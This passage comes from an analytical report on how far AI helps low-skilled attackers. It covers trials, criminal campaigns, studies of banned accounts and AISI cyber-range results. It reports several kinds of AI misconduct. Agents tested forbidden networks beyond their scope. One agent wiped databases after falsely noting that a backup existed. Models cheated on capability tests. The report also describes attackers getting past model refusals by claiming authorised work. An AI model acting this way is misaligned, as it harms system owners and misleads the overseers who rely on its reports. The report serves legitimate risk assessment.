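The agent on its own scored higher than the average person using it, but it earned its points by finding many weaknesses in the outer zone and never got past that zone. For an attacker who wants a company's data, 22 weaknesses in the outer zone could be worth less than one that opens the internal network.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together made progress that neither could easily make alone. The comparison with people working without AI supports this well, but the comparison with the agent working alone uses only one run. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get inside. Even if people added nothing and the agent alone matched their 65 per cent success rate, a single run would fail about a third of the time.

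The records of how people worked provide better evidence. Yu and colleagues identified 1,131 times when a person intervened, and in about half of them the person directed the next step. One participant's agent stalled on an application, so the participant moved it to another, which led into the internal networks. The agent working alone kept trying that first application. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to look further and the agent got in. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

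People who intervened more often also tended to score higher. This doesn't prove that intervening helped, because a test that is going well may give a person more decisions to make. The individual cases are more convincing, and they suggest that people often contributed persistence and a sense of where to look, while the agent did most of the technical work. Novices may be persistent too, but we can't tell from this trial how well they would choose between routes.

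### Attacks on targets outside the scope

The trial also provides rare experimental evidence about accidents. Yu and colleagues counted each operation against a forbidden machine, or scan of a forbidden network, as one out-of-scope action. Fifteen people with AI took such actions, compared with two without it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in a thousand.

The AI group took 505 out-of-scope actions and the other group took 8, but these totals are less reliable than the number of people who went outside the scope, because four participants accounted for 87 per cent of the AI group's total, with between 85 and 133 actions each. Without those four and their matched partners, 11 of the remaining 16 AI users still went outside the scope, compared with two of the 16 others.

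AI users may have taken more out-of-scope actions partly because they did more and saw more of the network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent working alone took 73 out-of-scope actions without reaching the internal networks. AI users also took 63 times as many out-of-scope actions as people without AI, but found less than three times as many weaknesses.

The agents had received the limits at the start. One participant asked an agent to check two permitted networks, and it found another network and tested it without asking. Another agent offered a forbidden network as an option. When the participant picked it, the agent treated the choice as authorisation, and carried on even after recognising that the original permission did not cover it. A third agent explicitly refused to leave the permitted scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run.

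Not all of these cases are clearly misuse or accident. The agent that tested an extra network without asking acted on its own, while the participant who picked a forbidden network was at least careless. Nobody outside was harmed, because the network was isolated. On a company's real network, the same actions could have hit systems whose owners had never agreed to a test.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 159 of whom had used AI for it in the past year. Among the 60 who usually gave the AI a goal and let it plan the steps, 43 per cent said that one of their most frequent problems was the AI going beyond the test's scope or other safety limits. Only one of the 18 who used AI for small tasks reported this. The respondents were volunteers, nearly all apparently in mainland China, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, they are consistent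 with the trial's finding that keeping a person involved does not reliably keep an agent within its limits.

### Why the results differ

The two trials differed in several ways, so we can't measure how much each difference contributed. The participants' skill may partly explain the gap in results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an in-person hacking competition where people with more expertise wrote prompts with more technical detail, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Yu and colleagues' participants would have known what to ask for and could often tell when an answer was wrong. But skill can't explain the whole gap, because RAND's technical participants appeared to gain even less than its novices.

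The scoring differed too. RAND's main measure was whether someone completed a whole chain, so someone who nearly finished counted the same as someone who barely started. Yu and colleagues gave points for every weakness, so partial progress counted. That helps explain the clear difference in scores, but not the gap in how many people reached the internal networks, which was also a yes-or-no result.

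I think the tools matter more. RAND's participants used chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves and describe the results to the chatbot. Yu and colleagues' participants had an agent that ran the commands and read the results. They also had a newer model and met fewer refusals.

RAND's follow-up is the best evidence that tools and models made the difference, because it used the same tasks. Sperisen and colleagues gave the earlier challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People with chatbots had been given eight hours and had almost never solved the hard ones. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only slightly, to deal with unresponsive processes.

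This study tested agents, not people. The researchers knew how to set up the software and recognise a stuck process, which some novices might not be able to do. One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. Even so, the result makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to what novices can do now, because the tool was at least partly what limited people in that trial, and it has since changed.

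Similarly, in a 2025 biology trial, AI did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex laboratory procedures. One explanation was that such work depends on practical know-how that text can't convey. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Better advice might still not have been enough, but the trial could not show this.

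There appears to be no published randomised trial of novices hacking with models from mid-2026 or later. One way to run such a trial would be to give everyone AI but vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design, in which people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had nothing to do with hacking, so that figure can't be applied to it. With this design, researchers don't have to keep a control group away from AI, but they measure only what the newer model adds.

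### What neither trial measured

Neither trial had a security team trying to find and remove the intruder. Yu and colleagues put an automatic web traffic filter in front of the outer zone, but no one was watching. An agent that makes hundreds of noisy attempts might do well in such a test, and just as well against a small firm with no one to check the alarms, but get caught quickly at a company with competent staff.

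The trials also gave every participant the same target. A criminal can skip a difficult network and look for an easier one, so the chance of breaking into a particular network in eight hours may understate what the same person could achieve in a month. Neither trial measured how many victims someone could attack at once, which is where an agent might help a lone attacker most.

Participants also did not have to negotiate a ransom or launder money, and because they had permission, they did not risk arrest or prison. A trial can show that AI makes someone able to break in, but we need evidence from real crimes to know whether that person would do it and whether they would profit.

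## What low-skilled attackers have done with AI

In the best-documented criminal cases, AI has helped individuals break into dozens or hundreds of organisations. But investigators have found little sign that the attackers made much money, and some were more skilled than the headlines suggested.

| Campaign | Attacker's apparent skill | Reported victims | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Familiar with standard methods | At least 17 organisations | Anthropic found it on its own service |
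| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | Some | Nine agencies | Gambit Security investigated |
| Firewall break-ins, January to February 2026 | Low to medium | Over 600 devices | Attacker's exposed server |
| Bissa scanner, reported April 2026 | Competent | Over 900 organisations | Attacker's exposed server |
| Addis Ababa, reported June 2026 | Low | At least 14 companies | Owner of a hijacked server copied the logs |
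| JadePuffer, reported July 2026 | Low, in one analyst's view | One main target | Sysdig recorded the agent's commands |
| BabidiGhost, reported November 2026 | Low | Over 50 organisations attacked | Attacker's exposed server |

### One extortionist and one state

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions within about a month. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for a way in, collected passwords and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. The attacker threatened to publish the data Claude had copied, rather than locking the victims' files. Claude also read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. These asked for between $75,000 and $500,000, occasionally more, though Anthropic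 reported no payments.

This attacker was probably not a beginner, since they had given Claude a file of preferred methods, though Claude still decided how best to get into each network and which data to take. The case is therefore better evidence that AI lets one experienced person do the work of a group than that it lets a beginner carry out attacks.

A few months later, a much better-resourced group used the same tool. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations in September 2025, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

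The group built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Most of the group's hacking tools were free programs that anyone can download. Its resources mattered because they gave it people to build the controlling software, choose valuable targets and check Claude's work, and apparently other teams to take over once Claude had gained access. The checking was needed because Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work. A beginner might have wasted days on these. A spy who wants a particular ministry's secrets can't switch to an easier target, so the group's few successes don't mean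 it was less capable than the extortionist.

### Easy targets in large numbers

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, somebody used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) reports that the attack exposed 195 million identities and tax records, along with 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure probably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

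Live Science attributes the attack to a small group, but Gambit Security, which investigated it, titled its technical report "A Single Operator, Two AI Platforms, Nine Government Agencies". Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker combined manual techniques with AI, which suggests some skill. It is unclear whether anyone sold the records.

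The next campaign needed less skill. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network. The attacker tried common passwords on firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet and required no second proof of identity, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

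The attacker used AI to plan the attacks and to write tools that sorted the stolen settings, which contained more passwords and maps of the victims' networks. In several organisations, the attacker then copied the complete database of staff passwords. The attacker also targeted backups, as criminals often do before using ransomware, but AWS reports no ransom.

Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* exaggerates the number of companies and the attacker's lack of skill. The attacker broke into 600 devices, some of which apparently belonged to the same organisation. AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium, since the person could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks.

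The attacker's own notes record repeated failures against all but the simplest targets. The AI wrote accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan, and usually moved on to an easier victim. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service a full map of a victim's network and asked how to get into the systems they still couldn't access. AI seems to have increased the number of break-ins this person could attempt much more than it increased their chance of success against a well-defended network.

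Claude had a smaller part in the Bissa scanner, a program that searched millions of internet addresses for a known flaw in a popular web framework. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) found that the operator had used it to break into more than 900 organisations and collect tens of thousands of files containing passwords and access keys. The operator then concentrated on the most valuable victims, especially in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. The operator's server held tax records and social security numbers belonging to clients of one of these victims, a tax advisory firm.

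The operator used Claude Code to understand, repair and improve the scanner, but the scanner carried out the attacks. A member of the investigating team said in iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026) that the operator "did not read as unsophisticated", but was not a top-tier developer either. Here AI saved a competent criminal time. Defenders could also have prevented much of the damage, because a fix for the flaw had been available since December 2025 and the recovered stolen files dated from April 2026.

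### Attackers who left the work to an agent

The man in Addis Ababa is the clearest example of a low-skilled attacker, because investigators could read what he typed. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recovered sessions with the two AI agents. He gave vague orders such as "recon this", short for reconnaissance, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it worked and collected the data.

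He hadn't paid for Claude. A software developer had been using it on a rented server. According to the logs, someone broke into that server on 2 February 2026 and copied everything to another machine two weeks later. Help Net Security reports that the man's files also contained other stolen copies, so he probably did this routinely.

The models refused the attacker only ten times, because he said he was doing authorised security work. Most refusals came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which an authorised tester would have no reason to do. He eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling access, and a report called "Goldmine" that ranked his victims by how much they might be worth. The logs contain no sign that he made any money.

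His mistakes are better evidence that he lacked skill than his vague orders, which an expert might also type to save time. He ran the agents on a server he had broken into, where the server's owner found them, and he asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name and education on it.

The JadePuffer attacker was also careless, but it is less certain how much of the attack that person carried out. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) presents Sysdig's evidence that an AI agent ran it. The agent issued more than 600 purposeful commands in a short time and diagnosed its own errors within seconds. It also explained its choices in comments, which people seldom write in throwaway code. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and then wiped whole databases. The agent wrote in one comment that the data was already backed up elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

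Clark calls this an extortion operation run from end to end by AI. But Sysdig doesn't know where the agent got the administrator's password it used to log in to the main target, so a person may have supplied it. Axios said that agents had negotiated with the victim, but Clark's first-hand report describes a ransom note and no negotiation.

The suspicion that the agent invented the payment address is hard to confirm. The address appears as an example in bitcoin's technical documentation, but it also belongs to a working account that has received about 46 bitcoin. The agent may have copied it from its training data, or the attacker may have controlled the account.

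In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of Expel argues that reports left out the person directing the agent, and that this person behaved like an amateur. The doubtful payment details didn't deter the attacker. According to Callahan's *The Ransomware That Runs Itself*, the same attacker later used a new program against the same systems.

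### Cases published since September 2026

The later cases include harm that is unrelated to ransom and that victims can't undo by restoring a backup. The politically motivated hacker mentioned earlier was a French speaker who targeted 42 European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and breached at least 14. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the hacker stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker combined stolen data with tens of millions of entries from other leaks, then published a search service where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

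The hacker also used Claude to develop an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The attack worked on at least four sites. This goes beyond the scripts that script kiddies run, but the hacker's own skill is uncertain, because a capable programmer using AI and a beginner relying on it could leave behind similar software.

Other attackers in Anthropic's report had more support or training. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established extortion group, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A separate espionage group, which included at least two computing undergraduates in China, attacked about 50 organisations, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The students had little experience by a spy agency's standards, but they weren't novices,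 since one had interned at a security company.

The most specific claim of income comes from one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who said they had collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies' bug bounty programs. The same person had also broken into both companies and tried to extort them. Another criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of stolen data, but the demand isn't evidence that anyone paid.

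Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (October 2026) reported that a security researcher had spent a couple of weeks watching a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Researchers put the cost at about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is less than $50 per company and well within the budget of RAND's second level of attacker, the lone professional.

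The low cost means that a person needs very little money to run such a campaign, though not necessarily very little skill. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) suggests the attacks weren't crude. Agents can also work in large groups. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers one of three AI-assisted campaigns that the security company TrendAI analysed.

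BabidiGhost, which the security company SOCRadar described in November, is closer to the popular picture of an unskilled hacker with a powerful agent. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a French speaker with almost no technical skill attacked more than 50 banks, insurers and town halls in nine days. The agent wrote the scanning programs, the attack code and the scripts for copying data out, and the hacker stole 10 gigabytes of data.

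The hacker stole data, not cash, so the word "rob" in the headline is misleading. In one order, the hacker asked for tidy files of 1,000 records each, including bank account numbers, and so may have been preparing to sell them. The hacker also did more work than the headline implies, typing 1,801 orders in nine days. That is about 200 a day, or one every three minutes over a ten-hour day. The agent replaced the hacker's technical knowledge, but it still needed a lot of direction.

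### A study of 832 banned accounts

We can't learn what AI-assisted attackers usually do from individual cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

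Of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking, 560, or 67 per cent, had used AI to write malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, had used it for lateral movement, a stage at which Britain's NCSC had expected AI not to help less-skilled attackers. Because the sample includes only banned accounts, the 67 per cent doesn't show how many Claude users write malicious software.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts:

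- Up to 35 points for the threat from the person, including how clear the intent was, how skilled the person seemed and how hard they tried to avoid detection.
- Up to 35 points for the model's contribution, with more points for tools that can act automatically.
- Up to 30 points for the actual or potential impact.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. If a curious beginner accidentally gets an agent to produce a working worm, the beginner might score 0 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 15 for impact. Multiplying these scores gives 0, but adding them gives 45, which would prompt the company to look more closely. The other copy of the study, on Anthropic's red-team site, acknowledges that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

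The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute much of the rise to people using AI inside networks they had already broken into, for example to find valid accounts and copy data out automatically. They accept that better detection may also have contributed.

The rise may reflect only a small change in scores, because many accounts could have been close to the threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding about six points to every score would raise the share from 33 to 56 per cent. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. If investigators began collecting fuller records of serious attacks, the average score could rise even if attackers' behaviour did not change.

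Skill made little difference to the scores. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's skill and the rest of the score, which means skill accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted* reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

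Guru and colleagues mainly measured what people tried to do with the model, while Talos looked at what they managed to build. That difference may explain why this result seems to contradict the Talos finding that an attacker's skill largely determines what AI can do for them. A beginner and an expert can both ask an agent to move through a network, but the expert may be much better at noticing when it has gone wrong. The firewall campaign fits this explanation, because its attacker used AI at every stage but struggled beyond the easy ones.

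### Who gets caught, and who tells the story

Careless attackers are easier to study. Exposed servers revealed the firewall campaign, the Bissa scanner and BabidiGhost, and the man in Addis Ababa left his logs on someone else's machine.

Published cases can make attackers look less skilled than they are as a group if unskilled attackers are more likely to leave their files exposed. Suppose 800 skilled and 200 unskilled people use AI for break-ins. If 1 per cent of the skilled attackers and 20 per cent of the unskilled ones leave their files exposed, investigators will find 8 skilled attackers and 40 unskilled ones. Five-sixths of the published cases would then involve unskilled attackers, even though they were a fifth of the total.

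The lack of confirmed income is only weak evidence that AI-assisted hacking is unprofitable, partly because of the same bias. Someone who can't secure a server may also be bad at laundering a ransom, while a careful criminal who gets paid may never appear in a report. Logs from an AI coding tool may also miss payments made through private messages and accounts that the tool never touches.

The companies that publish these cases also choose which ones to include. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. It sees only what people do with Claude, and nobody can similarly observe attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. That gap may have been fairly small in mid-2026, when Walton told Axios that hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT because open models took more expertise and computing power to run.

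Security companies sell protection, so a frightening case is good advertising. AI developers may want to look vigilant, but cases in which their safeguards blocked almost nothing are embarrassing. These incentives don't make the reports false, and some include details that weaken their main claims. AWS, for example, described the attacker's failures at length and said that basic precautions were the best defence. Such details are more credible than claims that a case is the first of its kind, because the publisher has less to gain from them.

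### What they would have done without AI

We can't tell from any of these reports how the same attackers would have fared without AI. AWS judged that the firewall campaign would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team, and Anthropic made similar judgements about its cases. These are informed opinions, but neither company had a comparison group.

How much AI added to the firewall attack depends on how many of the 600 devices the attacker could have broken into without it. If an ordinary password-guessing program would have got into 500, AI added only 100, but if the attacker would have managed just 50, AI added 550. Password guessing is old and easy to automate, so the attacker could plausibly have made most of the initial break-ins without AI. The attacker is less likely to have produced the custom tools used afterwards without it, having struggled to write or repair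 such programs.

Training and ready-made tools also complicate the comparison. SOCRadar's *WP Botnet Master* (2026) describes someone who built a system for guessing WordPress passwords, with 2.1 million logins, while taking a paid cybercrime course. The course provided a curriculum, a plan for a practice lab, a community of students and an AI-assisted workflow. SOCRadar says students needed almost no skill of their own, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to AI and how much to having a teacher.

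The evidence for uplift is strongest where AI did something the attacker probably couldn't have done or easily bought. The man in Addis Ababa got custom attack code by asking AI for it, as did BabidiGhost's hacker, who wrote in misspelled French. Both could have bought stolen passwords, so they might have carried out some break-ins without AI, but their campaigns would probably have been much smaller.

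Account bans could provide a rough test of how much AI helps an attacker. Investigators who have the attacker's files could compare the number and difficulty of break-ins before and after the ban. Many attackers would switch to another model, so this would measure the value of one service rather than of AI as a whole. Still, it would compare the same person's results before and after losing that service, which no published case has done.

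## What models can do alone, and how soon anyone can have it

Most of the attackers in these cases used models that have since been surpassed, so their results are a poor guide to what the same people could do now. To estimate that, we need to know what the best models can do without skilled guidance and how soon anyone can download an equally good one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures both.

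### Short tasks, task length and ranges

AISI's simplest tests are short tasks that each need one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, divides these tasks into four levels by how much experience a person would usually need to complete them.

| Level | Typical experience needed | Number of tasks |
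|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical job, such as data analyst, but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

These are the 70 tasks, out of a full set of 96, that AISI uses to compare old models with new ones. A model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. When AISI let agents use more computing power, their measured ability changed, as did the rate at which the best models appeared to improve. An attacker can exceed these limits by paying for more computing power.

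AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. If a model can handle one-hour tasks, its successor a year later could handle 2.8-hour tasks at the slower rate and 5.9-hour tasks at the faster one. Later models improved faster than either trend.

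AISI also builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which short tasks don't show. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Small chances of failure at each step add up over a long chain. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting through each of 32 steps will finish 19 per cent of its runs. At 99 per cent per step, it will finish 72 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but the example shows how a modest gain in skill can take a model from rarely finishing to usually finishing.

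### From a few successes to every run

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, with two successes in ten attempts according to gentic.news and three according to a later report. On short expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, but there were too few tasks for that difference to show which model is better. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 52.4 per cent.

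A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts that May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's announcement that the model also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had done it before.

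AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route that it had planted for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, covers Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. The range simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and that NCSC reviewed the design.

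| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | n/a |
| Median cost of a success | $168 | $429 | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months AISI spent on the range, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, AISI spent those months building it. Nobody has published how long human experts take on Zero Energy.

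Even after twelve successes in a row, the true success rate could be as low as about 78 per cent. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, is too large to be luck, but AISI thinks the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

How the models got in may matter more than how often, because an agent that only applies known methods depends, as script kiddies do, on someone else having found the way in. AISI described the models' work as "original and experimental security research" in which they formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. These were the range's first tests, so the models could not have learned the solution from a published account.

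### What the hardest range left out

AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security users. Someone with an ordinary account therefore can't count on the same help.

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff to respond to an alarm. A typical run by the better model took more than 15 hours, which could give a competent security team time to notice an intruder and shut it out. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports little progress in evasion, the skill that would matter most against such a team. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent for evasion, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for the older model.

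A setup mistake also gave the models more access than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they could reach internal systems from the start, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. Many real attackers would have little trouble getting in, since they can buy stolen logins or guess weak passwords, as the firewall attacker did. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

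The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had less to search but also fewer ways in, because there were no employees to trick. They also had no internet access, so they could not look things up or download tools. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems fair given the lack of employees and internet access.

OpenAI rates both models as "Critical" for hacking, its highest level of danger. A model qualifies if it can either develop working zero-days of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones,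 which may be where that ability stops. The Zero Energy and Irregular results can both be right, because "hardened" covers everything from a carefully configured office network to a system stripped of nearly every weakness.

Tests by the American contractor Booz Allen found sharper limits. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that nearly every model found a flaw the testers had planted, but all nine frontier models missed a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. This was a single flaw, and Mythos Preview has found thousands of others in real software, but the result still suggests that tests with planted flaws may overstate how well models find real ones.

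Scores can also mislead because models cheat. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. On a short task, a model that finds the answer in an unintended place looks more skilled than it is. In a cyber range with no planted route, cheating is harder to distinguish from skill, because a real attacker would also use an opening that the designers overlooked.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

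A model that only its developer can run is of limited use to a low-resource attacker. The question is when an equally capable open-weight model will appear. AISI measures the delay by finding a closed model with similar results and comparing the release dates:

lag = (release date of the open model) − (release date of the closed model that it matches)

In July 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks, but on cyber ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and also arrived at four months.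 Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likens the model's hacking skills to those of Opus 4.6.

AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges. When a model stalls partway through a range, it is also unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The open models' safeguards were a minor obstacle. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

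Later that month, a joint British and American test suggested that the lag on the most dangerous skills might be much longer. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never took full control of a program in 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. Kimi K3 also did much worse on The Last Ones.

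The Decoder suggested that open models lag on hacking because developers sometimes train them on closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. Closed models' filters block requests for help with advanced attacks, so the answers include plenty of good programming but hardly any hacking. If distillation were the main way that open models improved, their lag on hacking would persist or grow even as they caught up in other areas.

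Within weeks, Z.ai showed that a developer can also get the skill through targeted practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had its next model, GLM-5.3, practise security tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai's description, *GLM-5.3*, says the model was built on the same base as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled that model's results on exploitation tests. Hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected as it extended the later stages of training.

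Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, an ability Mythos Preview was the first to show in April. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for restricting such models, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

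In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at the upper end of AISI's range. Barry works at Epoch AI, a research group that combines many hacking tests into one index. Its estimate may differ from AISI's partly because the two measure the lag to different dates. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the result as a comparison between the best open model "today" and the best closed models of six to seven months before, or roughly March and April. AISI instead compares release dates. GLM-5.3 had been available since late August, so its lag by AISI's method would be about five months.

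The gap is therefore smallest on the day a strong open model comes out, and it grows until the next one. Epoch's figure better describes what is available to an attacker on a given day, while AISI's is more useful for predicting when a particular ability will arrive.

The newest comparison again puts the open-weight model about five months behind the closed one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's latest model, whose weights came out in November, with a closed model from June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on a range called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts each are too few to say which is better. Only Kimi completed a harder version, and it did so once. Neither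 model broke into Zero Energy.

### What an attempt costs

AISI and Epoch AI also reported what the models cost to run.

| Test | Model | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, one full-length run | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | About $85 | Did not finish |
| The Last Ones, one full-length run | GLM-5.2 (open) | About $46 | Got about as far as Opus 4.5 |
| The Last Ones, one full-length run | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | Got less far |
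| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | About $42 per success | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | $168 (median) | 12 of 12 |
| Exploits for Firefox | GLM-5.3 (open) | About $1,000 each | Worked on six releases |

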